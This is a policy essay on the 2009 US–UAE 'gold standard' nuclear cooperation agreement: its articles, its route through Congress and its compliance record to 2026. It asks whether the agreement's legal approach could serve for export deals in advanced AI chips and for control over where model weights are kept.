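# The 2009 US–UAE nuclear "gold standard" agreement as a model for AI compute deals

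## What reactor deals and AI compute deals hand over, and how states bind themselves

In a 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel on its territory. The UAE wanted nuclear power stations, which it later bought from South Korea. In August 2010 a State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard" (Kerr and Nikitin, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2026). The term now covers any US nuclear agreement in which the partner gives up both technologies, though members of Congress often use it only for agreements that also require the partner to accept wider international inspection.

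The UAE now wants another American technology with military uses, the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence. A large US-backed AI campus is under construction in Abu Dhabi. The UAE accepted a binding limit at home to get nuclear technology. Could it accept one to get AI chips? Answering that requires some background in physics and computing, and more in American constitutional law.

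### Reactors, fuel and two routes to a bomb

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to produce heat, which boils water into steam that drives a turbine. Only one variety of uranium, uranium-235, splits readily enough for this, and it makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Most power reactors, including the UAE's, need fuel that is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment raises the proportion to that level, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones.

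A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium to 5 per cent can also enrich it further. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that lobbies against the spread of nuclear weapons, gives 90 per cent as weapons grade and notes that a plant which has reached 20 per cent has already done most of the enrichment work needed to get there. Counting atoms shows roughly why. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 per cent, the plant must remove about 860 of the others. Removing another 105 brings the uranium to 20 per cent, and removing 27 more brings it to 90 per cent. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, and the effort does not track the count exactly, but a country that can make reactor fuel in bulk is most of the way to making bomb material.

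The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in a running reactor when some of the heavier uranium absorbs neutrons. In used fuel, the plutonium is mixed with uranium and with waste too radioactive to handle without shielding. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel and chemically separates out the plutonium.

A country that has a reactor but no enrichment or reprocessing plant buys its fuel abroad and cannot turn the used fuel into a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's December 2010 study, *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, concluded that such a programme carries little proliferation risk. It quoted Mohamed ElBaradei, who in 2007 headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civil nuclear programmes: "One nuclear reactor by itself means nothing". ElBaradei worried about industrial-scale enrichment, which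 could give a country a bomb within a few months.

Some risk remains. A civil programme can provide cover for buying equipment that a weapons programme also needs, according to the same study, though the weapons programme would still need its own secret facilities. Inspection makes the remaining risk tolerable. Under arrangements known as safeguards, the IAEA keeps account of a country's nuclear material and sends inspectors to check it. Power reactors are easy to inspect because they are enormous and their fuel comes in countable assemblies. Centrifuges are much harder to monitor because they fit into small buildings or underground halls, and the Arms Control Association cites Iran and North Korea as evidence of how hard such sites are to find. The negotiators of 2009 could therefore draw a fairly clear line between power reactors, which the UAE could have, and enrichment and reprocessing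 plants, which it could not.

### Chips, models and weights

*Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, uses "compute" to mean specialised chips in massive data centres and the calculating power they generate. The chips do many calculations in parallel. The data centre powers and cools them and connects them so that thousands can work on one job. CNAS considers compute the most controllable part of AI because chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain, whereas ideas and know-how spread by themselves.

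The AI model behind a modern chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a modest amount of code that combines them with the user's input. Training starts with nearly random weights and repeatedly makes small adjustments to them, using an enormous quantity of text and other data, until the outputs become useful. For a leading model, this occupies a huge number of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model uses the weights to calculate an answer without changing them. One answer takes very little computing, but serving millions of people can also fill data centres.

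Training a model produces a file of weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized hard drive. Anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model without the developer's permission. They can also train it further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. They can copy it as often as they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies. This is why weight custody (control over where the copies are and who can reach them) matters.

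A host state could come away from an AI deal with any of three things.

- **Chips.** The host, or a company there, can run any model whose weights it has, including those that developers publish for anyone to download. With enough chips it can train models of its own. The supplier state can stop sending more, but the ones already delivered keep working.
- **Use of a model.** The customer sends a request over a network and gets an answer back, while the weights stay with the provider. The provider can record the requests, refuse some of them, or close the account.
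- **A copy of the weights.** The host can run and alter the model for as long as it has chips to run it on, whatever happens to its relations with the supplier.

Use is the easiest of these to withdraw, but even use can pass on know-how. CNAS gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a little more than four months after the American company OpenAI released o1, with about the same performance. Many people believe that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, possibly through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. If so, DeepSeek got much of the benefit of o1 without having its weights.

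The three also overlap in practice. An American company that serves its model from a data centre in Abu Dhabi has to load the weights onto machines there. A copy is then on Emirati soil, even if no Emirati has any right to access it, and keeping control of it depends on encryption, locks, staff and law, without the added protection of distance.

A power reactor cannot enrich uranium, but the chips that answer customers' questions can also, in large enough numbers, train a new model. The host would then have model weights that nobody handed over. So an AI deal cannot copy the 2009 agreement's line between permitted and forbidden facilities. It would have to limit what the host does with its chips or how many it has. CNAS leans towards limiting the amount of compute. It wants the most advanced training kept in the United States and its closest allies, with partners elsewhere getting "subfrontier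 levels of compute". That recommendation comes from a report about preserving American leadership, and a host state might see it differently.

### How firmly a promise can hold

Governments can write down such a limit in several ways, with large legal differences between them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the American AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia still had significant gaps in governance and oversight. Filling those gaps means choosing a legal form. The options are listed below from weakest to strongest.

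*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide to how international commitments work in American law, classes joint statements as non-binding instruments, which carry moral and political weight but create no legal duty. A President can make or abandon one in a day, without Congress. The UAE's nuclear pledge was still at this stage in April 2008, when the US and the UAE signed a memorandum recording the UAE's policy of forgoing enrichment and reprocessing. Either government could then have walked away without breaking any law.

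A company undertaking binds the company that gives it but commits the host state to nothing. If the undertaking is a contract, say between an American chip supplier and an Emirati data-centre operator, the other side can sue or stop delivering when the company breaks it. The two companies can also agree to change the contract at any time. If the company has only announced a policy, it can change that policy on its own.

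Undertakings become firmer when a government writes them into an export licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) oversees chip exports, and its licensing rules, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, make the exporter responsible for most of a licence's conditions. The exporter must send the relevant conditions in writing to the foreign parties and, where the licence requires it, collect their written acknowledgement. A condition can therefore apply to an Emirati operator but not to the Emirati state, though BIS can hold up a licence until the other government gives an assurance about how the buyer will use the goods.

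Licence conditions are also short-lived. A licence normally runs for four years, and BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. If an item stops needing a licence, the exporter and any foreign buyer who agreed to conditions are released from them, though they remain liable for earlier violations. This has become a real prospect for the UAE, because in July 2026 BIS began to let government agencies and certain named companies there receive advanced chips without a licence.

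BIS made that change by regulation. A regulation reaches much further than a single licence because it covers everyone who exports the goods, re-exports them or transfers them within the country, but BIS can change it. The July rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July, the same day it went on public display, and the law exempted it from the usual notice and public comment. Its approval of two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Under the eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*, BIS can also suspend or revoke licence exceptions, the standing permissions to ship without a licence that many export regulations grant.

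An agency can even abandon a regulation without repealing it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most of the world. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, and that a senior official told Congress in July 2026 that no replacement was coming. A worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips remains in the regulations, according to the Federal Register, but BIS enforces it only for some destinations and buyers. A foreign government that had planned around the rule would have seen it dropped within four months, before exporters had to comply with its main requirements.

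An executive agreement, by contrast, binds both states under international law. If one breaks it, the other has a legal grievance and whatever remedies the text provides. The President concludes it without a Senate vote, and by Mulligan's account more than 90 per cent of American international agreements take this form. Some rest on the President's own constitutional powers, some on an earlier treaty, and some, known as congressional-executive agreements, on legislation. Both governments must agree to change the text, but leaving is easier. A President can end an agreement that rests only on presidential power, but if it rests on legislation, the statute may restrict withdrawal. Justice Department lawyers argued in 2018 that if the statute doesn't address withdrawal, the President may leave without asking Congress. Some scholars disagreed, and no court has settled the question.

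The strongest form of commitment is a treaty in the American sense, which two thirds of the Senate must approve before the President ratifies it. It also binds both states, but in practice it is not much harder to leave than an executive agreement. The Constitution does not mention withdrawal, and since the middle of the twentieth century Presidents have usually ended treaties on their own, on whatever notice the text required. A treaty is stronger mostly because a commitment approved by two thirds of the Senate has support in both parties, which makes a later President less likely to want to leave.

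The UAE's nuclear agreement is a 123 agreement, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires one before the United States can export reactors, their critical parts or their fuel. Kerr and Nikitin classify 123 agreements as congressional-executive agreements, so the UAE's is not a treaty in this sense. The statute sets nine conditions for the text, including permanent safeguards on whatever the United States supplies and an American veto over enriching or reprocessing it. The UAE also promised to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, which the statute does not require.

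Congress then has 90 days of session to review the agreement. If it does nothing, the agreement can enter into force. To stop it, both houses must pass a resolution of disapproval and either get the President's signature or override a veto. An ordinary 123 agreement that the President wants will therefore fail only if two thirds of each house vote against it, whereas a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate in favour. The UAE agreement took almost seven months to enter into force. The two governments signed it on 21 May 2009, the review ended on 17 October, and it took effect on 17 December. It runs until December 2039. The agreement only permits trade, and each export still needs its own licence or other authorisation.

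Chip exports have no equivalent of section 123. The July 2026 rule rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets BIS approve exports without a binding agreement with the receiving government. The two governments could still make one, and whether the President could do so alone would depend on its terms. US courts have never defined which agreements need the Senate's consent. The State Department considers several factors, including how far the agreement commits the nation as a whole, how long it will last, whether it needs new legislation and what Congress prefers. An agreement in which the UAE accepted limits and the United States only granted licences it already had the power to grant would probably need little from Congress, while a promise to keep supplying chips for thirty years, whoever was President, would need much more.

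## 2008–2009: how the UAE agreement made a policy binding

Between March 2008 and May 2009, the UAE renounced enrichment and reprocessing in a policy paper, then in a memorandum, then in the preamble to an agreement, and finally in one of the agreement's articles. The promise hardly changed, but it became much harder to back out of.

### From white paper to Article 7

Emirati officials worked on the policy paper for six months and consulted the IAEA and eight governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, according to *UAE unveils nuclear white paper* (2008) in the business magazine MEED. The cabinet endorsed the paper in March 2008 and the government published it on 20 April. According to the paper, the UAE wanted reactors despite being an oil exporter because it would need 40 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2020, up from 16 at the time, and expected to run short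 of gas. Sun and wind could cover only 6 to 7 per cent of peak demand. By the summer of 2009, the government had not released the financial data behind its choice of nuclear power, according to Aaron Stein's study *U.S. – UAE Nuclear Cooperation*.

The paper also listed what the UAE would do to reassure other countries about its reactors. It would work openly with the IAEA, accept the Additional Protocol (the agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access) and buy its fuel abroad under long-term contracts instead of enriching or reprocessing at home. The government hoped this would become "a new model" for states without nuclear weapons. So the UAE had offered the central concession before anyone negotiated a 123 agreement, although it had consulted eight governments, so it is hard to know whose idea the concession was.

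The memorandum with the United States followed a day after publication. Negotiators had a full 123 agreement by November 2008, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the Emirati foreign minister, Abdullah bin Zayed, signed it on 15 January 2009, five days before President Bush left office. Bush never sent it to Congress, reportedly because the UAE asked him to wait. Stein attributes this to the UAE's humiliation in 2006 over Dubai Ports World, a state-owned Emirati company. The US government's foreign investment committee had approved the company's takeover of operations at six American ports, but an uproar in Congress forced it to sell them. The UAE did not want to go through that again with a departing President.

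Under the January text, the United States could already cancel the agreement if the UAE went back on its commitment, as World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE* reported at the time, and could take back what it had supplied. But the commitment appeared only in the preamble, where governments usually set out their aims and background. Critics in Congress and elsewhere argued that a pledge there might not bind the UAE, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., UAE Sign New Nuclear Cooperation Pact*.

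The new Obama administration and the UAE reopened the text, mainly to add an explicit prohibition on enrichment and reprocessing in the UAE, which became Article 7. Hillary Clinton and Steven Chu, the Secretaries of State and Energy, gave this reason in a memorandum to the President that appears in the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), the set of documents sent to Congress. Deputy Secretary of State James Steinberg and the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, signed the new version on 21 May 2009, and Obama sent it to Congress the same day.

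The January text already let the United States cancel the agreement if the UAE built an enrichment plant. Article 7, added in the May text, made such a plant a breach of international law. Without it, the UAE would have lost its American supplies but could have said that it had broken no promise. A right to cancel also has no further effect once the United States uses it, whereas Article 7 can go on binding the UAE after the rest of the agreement has ended, for reasons given below under Article 17.

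The UAE added a domestic ban on enrichment and reprocessing in early October 2009 with Federal Law 6, which also set up a nuclear regulator. The UAE can repeal that law by itself, but it needs American consent to change Article 7 of the agreement.

### Ninety days in Congress

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets nine conditions, which appear in the U.S. Code under *The Public Health and Welfare*. The State Department matched them to the text of the UAE agreement in a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which the law requires for every such agreement.

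| Section 123 requirement | Clause in the UAE agreement |
|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards on supplied items for as long as the partner has them, even if the agreement ends | Articles 10 and 17 |
| 2. IAEA safeguards on all the partner's peaceful nuclear activities | Article 10 |
| 3. No use in nuclear explosives or for any military purpose | Article 9 |
| 4. A US right to get supplied items back if the partner sets off a nuclear explosive or ends its IAEA safeguards | Article 13 |
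| 5. No transfer to unauthorised people or to other countries without US consent | Article 5 |
| 6. Adequate physical security | Article 8 |
| 7. No enrichment, reprocessing or similar alteration of supplied material without US approval | Article 6 |
| 8. US approval in advance of any store for plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium | Article 5 |
| 9. The same conditions for anything the partner builds with sensitive nuclear technology from the United States | Not needed, because Article 3 bars the transfer of such technology |

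None of the nine requirements made Article 7 necessary. The seventh comes closest, but it covers only American-linked material. A partner that met all nine could still build an enrichment plant with its own or another supplier's equipment, as long as it kept American-linked uranium out of the plant and let the IAEA inspect the plant.

The President can exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements, but it then takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. The UAE agreement needed no exemption, so it went through the ordinary 90-day review. The President consults the foreign affairs committees of the two houses for 30 days, and the agreement is then before Congress as a whole for 60. Both committees must hold hearings. Kerr and Nikitin explain that if a committee has not reported on the resolution within 45 days, the resolution leaves the committee automatically, so a chairman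 cannot keep it there. Weekends count towards the 90 days, but days when either house has formally adjourned for more than three days do not, which is why the review lasted from 21 May until 17 October.

Opponents of the agreement raised many concerns about Iran. Dubai had been the main shipping point for Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to Stein, the network sent centrifuge equipment to Dubai under false end-user certificates and repackaged it for the real customers. In September 2008 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment against eight people and eight companies over a later operation based in Dubai. Prosecutors alleged that it had shipped American goods to Iran, including more than 5,000 integrated circuits and 12,000 microcontrollers. Mayrow and three other companies allegedly took turns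 placing orders so that no single buyer attracted attention. American officials said that the same types of parts had turned up in roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The UAE had passed a stronger export-control law in August 2007, six months after the Commerce Department proposed a tougher licensing category that many people took to be aimed at the UAE. The Congressional Research Service found that by mid-2010 the UAE had still not issued the regulations to implement the law or fully staffed the office that would oversee it. In the UAE's defence, Otaiba had written to the Commerce Secretary in September 2008 listing six interceptions of Iran-bound ships since June.

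Representative Ileana Ros-Lehtinen proposed to block the agreement until the President certified that the UAE had tightened its controls and stopped the traffic to Iran. Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval on the day the agreement reached Congress. Representative Brad Sherman complained that the administration had "missed an opportunity to leverage this agreement" for better export controls.

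Sherman had a point about the text. Article 2 lists export control and border security among the areas of cooperation but sets no standard or deadline. Article 5 forbids the UAE to pass on nuclear items it receives under the agreement, so it would not cover a microcontroller that a Dubai trading company had bought from an American electronics firm. The negotiators strictly limited what the UAE could build but left the control of goods passing through its ports to other channels.

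Congress still let the agreement through. Representative Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that its conditions went beyond what international rules and American law required. Supporters introduced resolutions of approval in both houses in July, and Ros-Lehtinen co-sponsored the House one despite her own bill, which had only nine co-sponsors that month. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs held a hearing on 8 July, recorded in its *Nuclear Cooperation with the United Arab Emirates* (2009), and a Senate subcommittee held another on 7 October, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *The Proposed U.S.-UAE Agreement on Civilian Nuclear Cooperation* (2009). Iran came up again, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, saw no sign of opposition broad enough to stop the agreement. The 90 days ended on 17 October. The Emirati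 cabinet approved the agreement on 26 October, and it took effect when the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes on 17 December.

### What the articles control

Articles 3 to 6 govern what the United States may supply and what the UAE may do with it. Article 3 excludes weapons data and any non-public information that would help to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Article 4 allows the United States to send reactors and fuel, but not enrichment or reprocessing plants or their major parts. The fuel must be low-enriched, which the agreement defines as below 20 per cent uranium-235, except for small samples and the like. Article 5 requires both governments to agree in advance on where the UAE stores the material, and forbids the UAE to send supplied items abroad unless both agree. Article 6 forbids the UAE to enrich or reprocess supplied material unless both governments agree.

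Articles 5 and 6 also cover the plutonium that forms in American fuel, although the United States never exported the plutonium itself. If the reactor came from another country, the controls apply in proportion to the American share of the uranium. For example, if a quarter of the uranium that produced some plutonium was American, the United States would have rights over a quarter of that plutonium. This mattered because the UAE went on to buy its reactors from South Korea and could buy fuel from several countries.

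Article 7 applies even when no American goods are involved. The UAE may not have "sensitive nuclear facilities" on its territory. Article 1 defines these as plants mainly for enrichment, reprocessing, making heavy water or making fuel that contains plutonium. The UAE also may not carry out activities on its territory "for, or relating to" enrichment or reprocessing, a phrase that, on a plain reading, covers laboratory research. An Emirati centrifuge plant that used only local uranium and equipment from a third country would still break Article 7.

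The ban applies only within the UAE's territory, so its wording does not appear to prevent the UAE from buying a share in an enrichment company abroad. It also does not cover the harmless parts of the fuel business. The UAE may mine uranium and could make ordinary fuel assemblies from imported low-enriched uranium.

Arms Control Today reported a more serious criticism, that the restriction did not apply to other suppliers such as France. In one sense this was wrong, because the UAE would break its promise to the United States if it acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant from any supplier. But France had made no matching promise to withhold one. Emirati officials said their agreement with France mentioned the UAE's policy only in its preamble, though it did not provide for transfers of the technology either. If the UAE did break Article 7, the United States could withdraw only American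 goods and cooperation, which would do less harm if the UAE had bought little from America.

Article 8 requires the UAE to protect supplied equipment and material to at least the level the IAEA recommends. Article 9 bans using either for nuclear explosives or any military purpose, though a military base may draw electricity from the ordinary grid. Article 10 requires IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities in the UAE, whatever their origin, and a national system to account for supplied material. Either government can ask the other for a report on its stocks.

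After a serious breach of Articles 5 to 10 or of the UAE's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, Article 13 allows the United States to stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied along with any plutonium made from it, and terminate the agreement on 90 days' written notice. This goes well beyond the legal minimum in Section 123, which requires a right of return only after a nuclear explosion or the end of IAEA safeguards. But the United States must pay fair market value for whatever it takes back. It must also consider whether the breach was deliberate and, if it was not, try to give the UAE a reasonable time to correct it. Taking back a shipment of fresh fuel would be fairly simple, but removing a reactor that had been running for ten years would probably be impractical.

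Most of the remaining articles cover how the agreement runs. Article 11 lets another supplier with the same rights over an item exercise them on behalf of both suppliers. The State Department noted that earlier agreements had similar clauses and that nobody had ever used them. Article 12 preserves each country's right to peaceful nuclear energy under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the 1968 treaty in which most states promised not to acquire them. The UAE could therefore say that it still had a right to enrich and had chosen not to use it. Under Article 14, either side can request a review at any time, but changes need the consent of both. Article 15 leaves disputes to negotiation or another peaceful method that both accept, so neither can take the other to court without its consent. Article 16 leaves the bookkeeping to a separate administrative arrangement.

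Article 17 sets a term of 30 years, until 2039, which the two governments can extend. It also keeps Articles 5 to 10, Article 13 and the Agreed Minute in force after the agreement ends, for as long as the UAE has any US-supplied items that still matter for safeguards. That could be decades, because used fuel remains radioactive for a very long time. If the agreement expired and the UAE no longer had any such items, the prohibition in Article 7 would also lapse, leaving only the domestic ban.

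### Inspectors and equal terms

The Agreed Minute is an annex with the same legal force as the articles. Three of its provisions do much of the work.

One provision bars the United States from licensing any nuclear exports under the agreement until the UAE brings the Additional Protocol into force. Without the protocol, IAEA inspectors can check only the sites and activities that a government declares. With it, Stein explains, they can visit at short notice, take environmental samples beyond the declared sites and ask about nuclear research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. This makes the protocol much more useful for checking compliance with Article 7, since a government breaking the ban would be unlikely to declare the banned plant.

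The UAE also had to give up its Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most inspection rules for countries with almost no nuclear material. These conditions had to be met first, so the United States did not have to rely on a promise to comply later. The UAE signed the Additional Protocol in April 2009 and brought it into force on 20 December 2010, a year after the 123 agreement took effect. During that year, the United States could not issue export licences under the agreement.

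Another provision covers the possibility that the IAEA stops applying safeguards in the UAE. The two governments must then consult at once on an equivalent system, in which the United States has the right to:

- review the designs of supplied equipment and of any facility that handles supplied material;
- require records and reports that account for the material;
- send inspectors who can go wherever they need to in order to account for it, install their own devices and take their own measurements.

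The UAE can object to individual inspectors but cannot unreasonably refuse to accept them, and its officials may accompany them. Another country can join the inspections if the US and the UAE both agree. The American rights are suspended once both governments accept that the IAEA is inspecting again.

These are strong rights for one country to have on another's territory, but like Articles 5 and 6, they are tied to the supplied goods. An American inspector could count the fuel in an Emirati reactor, but nothing in the list would allow a search of an unrelated warehouse for centrifuges. If IAEA inspections ended, the United States would know much more about its own uranium than about whether the UAE was complying with Article 7.

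The third is the equal-terms clause. The United States confirms that its terms for the UAE "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East in a nuclear cooperation agreement. If one of those states gets better terms, as Saudi Arabia arguably did in 2026, the UAE can ask for full details. The United States must supply them as far as its laws and its agreement with that state allow. The UAE can also ask for consultations "regarding the possibility of amending this Agreement" to restore equality.

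The clause gives the UAE only a right to consultation. It does not release the UAE from Article 7, either automatically or on demand. Any amendment would still need American consent under Article 14. The UAE also could not use Article 13 to terminate the agreement, because the breaches listed there do not include a failure to keep terms equal.

Later accounts tend to make the clause sound stronger than it is. Stein describes it as allowing the UAE to renegotiate, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the agreement "permits revision" if a neighbour gets more permissive terms. Both descriptions are accurate if they mean that the two sides can discuss and agree on a change. The Congressional Research Service went further and read the clause as setting minimum standards for later American agreements in the region. But the clause does not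 forbid the United States from offering a neighbour looser terms. It only guarantees talks with the UAE afterwards.

That conversation could still help the UAE. The clause opens with an unqualified assurance, so if the United States refused to restore equality, the UAE would have a fair grievance to raise when it wanted something else. The idea came from a 1981 agreement with Egypt, whose clause opens in almost the same words. The UAE version added the right to see the neighbour's terms and the procedure for discussing them.

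### One load of fuel

With the Additional Protocol in force, an American company selling fuel for a reactor in the UAE can apply for an export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American civil nuclear regulator. Article 4 limits the fuel to low-enriched uranium, in an amount that both governments agree the UAE needs. Under the Agreed Minute, the Emirati authorities confirm to the American authorities that the shipment will be subject to the agreement.

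Once the fuel arrives, Article 8 requires the UAE to guard it, and under Article 10 both the UAE and the IAEA keep records of it. Article 5 allows it to be stored only in a facility that both governments have approved. The statute requires such approval only for plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium, so the agreement is again stricter than it had to be. Article 6 allows the operator to irradiate the fuel in the reactor, and Article 9 bars military use of the fuel and of the plutonium that forms inside it.

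A few years later the operator moves the used fuel from the reactor to a storage pool. Article 5 applies again, so both governments must have agreed to the pool. Article 6 forbids the UAE to reprocess this fuel without American consent, and Article 7 forbids it to reprocess any fuel on its territory. Even cutting up a used fuel rod to study it requires agreement. If the two governments agreed to reprocessing, the Agreed Minute would require it to happen in another country.

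The UAE can store the fuel itself or send it to France or the United Kingdom for storage or reprocessing, and the Agreed Minute gives American consent to this in advance. The UAE must keep records, notify the United States of each shipment and confirm beforehand that the material will stay within Euratom, the European nuclear community, under the US–Euratom agreement. Plutonium separated in reprocessing cannot return to the UAE without a further agreement. The British option seems to have closed because the UAE can no longer give the required confirmation for a shipment to Britain. According to Kerr and Nikitin, a separate US–UK agreement replaced the Euratom one for Britain at the end of 2020.

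The United States can also require the UAE to send the fuel to the United States, or to a third country that both accept, in "exceptional circumstances of concern from a nonproliferation standpoint." It does not have to show that the UAE has broken any rule. If the fuel goes to the United States, the UAE receives its fair market value. Article 17 keeps all these controls in force after the agreement expires in 2039 if the fuel is still in its pool in the UAE.

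### What the UAE got, and what it gave up

Besides permitting trade, the agreement gave the UAE a weak assurance about fuel supply. Under Article 4, the United States must "endeavor" to take whatever steps are necessary and feasible to ensure a reliable supply, including timely exports, so it could honour the agreement and still fail to deliver. A more practical provision requires the two sides to consider that the UAE has given up making its own fuel when they decide how much it may hold. This supports allowing larger reserves, which would protect the UAE from a cut-off better than a promise to try to supply fuel.

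The UAE also asked for and got advance consent to ship used fuel to Europe. Its negotiators argued that a country that renounces reprocessing has fewer ways to deal with its waste. The State Department accepted this and liked the idea of used fuel leaving the Middle East. Outside the Euratom agreement, only Japan, Switzerland and Norway had such consent at the time. The United States also promised not to withhold its consents for commercial advantage, which protected the UAE from delays meant to help an American company win a contract.

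American business groups expected the agreement to bring them business, and in January 2009 the head of the National Association of Manufacturers spoke of large commercial opportunities. The main contract, worth tens of billions of dollars, went to the Korea Electric Power Corporation a year later, though American firms found work as consultants and managers. For the UAE, American approval was probably worth more than the hardware. Congress had associated the country with Khan and Iranian front companies, but two administrations called it a model for the region. Washington also gained a Gulf state it could contrast with Iran, which insisted on enriching uranium.

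The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing, neither of which it had. In its assessment, the State Department found that the country had "virtually no indigenous science and technology base" in nuclear matters, no fuel-cycle plants and no plutonium or enriched uranium. The government therefore did not have to close a facility, dismiss its engineers or explain the loss of a source of national pride to the public. The Carnegie Endowment notes that most countries have also found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it, and when Rice signed the first version of the agreement, she called enrichment and reprocessing "expensive" as well as dangerous.

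The promise had drawbacks for the UAE, but most of them lay in the future. The UAE accepted that foreign suppliers could interrupt its fuel or raise the cost, despite the concern in the white paper about depending on imported energy. It also gave up the option of changing its mind if its neighbours began to enrich uranium. In 2009, Jordan was already reluctant to sign the same promise. It had an estimated 70,000 tonnes of uranium in the ground, and some of its officials hoped to host a regional enrichment centre.

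## 2010–2026: whether the nuclear standard held

The UAE has kept its promise, but only Taiwan has since accepted the same terms. In July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, the UAE's much larger neighbour, that could lead to uranium enrichment on Saudi territory.

### The UAE's own record

A South Korean consortium built the Arab world's first commercial nuclear power station at Barakah, on the UAE coast west of Abu Dhabi. Lagona's *Exception by Design* puts the contract at twenty billion dollars. Construction began in 2012, and the last of the four reactors entered service in 2024.

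The UAE developed nuclear power without seeking to enrich uranium, according to the Associated Press report *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*, published by PBS. Its policy is still to send used fuel abroad under international supervision instead of reprocessing it. The transfer can wait because the fuel first spends 20 years in cooling pools and then goes into dry casks, according to Ganapathy (2026) in *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*. The Additional Protocol has let IAEA inspectors look beyond declared sites since December 2010, so the record does not rest only on the government's word.

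The UAE has given up little by complying so far, since it can buy fuel for Barakah abroad. Nour Eid, a researcher in Paris, told the German broadcaster DW that the UAE had always wanted nuclear power more for the prestige of being the first Arab country to have it than for military reasons. If that is right, the UAE has had little wish to do what the agreement forbids.

The promise came under some strain in 2015, when the United States and five other powers agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme, but let it go on enriching uranium. Representative Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then described a phone call with Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador who had signed the 2009 agreement. In an Associated Press story that Arab News carried, Royce said Otaiba had told him that the UAE "no longer felt bound" by its pledge and that America's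 friends would now want to enrich too.

Royce's account of the conversation is thin evidence. He opposed the Iran deal and had warned that it would start a nuclear race, so the conversation suited his argument. He also conceded that Otaiba had not explicitly said the UAE was abandoning the agreement. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, told a House hearing that he knew of no Emirati request to change the agreement. The Emirati embassy replied only that the government "has not formally changed its views". It did not deny the conversation, and the word "formally" left open the possibility that the government's views had changed informally.

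The UAE would have struggled to turn its complaint into a legal claim, because the equal-terms clause compares the UAE's terms with those in other American nuclear cooperation agreements in the region, and the Iran deal was not one. The political complaint was much stronger, since Iran had built enrichment plants in secret and could go on enriching, while the UAE had volunteered not to enrich at all. The UAE took the matter no further, and the ban stayed in place.

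### Why so few partners followed

After 2009, American negotiators tried to get similar terms from other countries, according to FPRI's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), but mostly failed. The United States has 26 nuclear cooperation agreements in force. Menton's *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (2026) counts only two that meet the standard, those with the UAE and Taiwan.

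The count is a little unfair because many of the 26 agreements are older than the standard, but the later ones are not encouraging either. Lagona lists Taiwan, which accepted the terms in 2013, and Vietnam and South Korea, which signed agreements without them in 2014 and 2015. Taiwan was badly placed to refuse because it depends on the United States for its defence.

South Korea had much more to lose than the UAE. It had a large nuclear industry, which was then building Barakah, and a country that sells reactors has a commercial reason to want to supply the fuel as well. It could also point to Japan, which has advance American consent to reprocess used fuel. As a compromise, the 2015 agreement allowed South Korea to enrich uranium to below 20 per cent if a high-level commission of the two governments agreed. The United States withheld its agreement for ten years, until President Trump dropped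 the opposition in November 2025. The two governments are now negotiating the scope of a South Korean programme, according to the Arms Control Association. The programme will not use American technology. Sharon Squassoni complains in the Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia’s Gilded Nuclear Sweetheart Deal* (2026) that Trump seemed to need only a few minutes to bypass the elaborate process in the 2015 text.

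Vietnam had no such industry, and the United States still accepted a weaker commitment than the UAE's. The 2014 agreement records Vietnam's intention to rely on the international fuel market, but only in the preamble. The UAE's promise had also been in a preamble until the United States insisted on putting it in an article.

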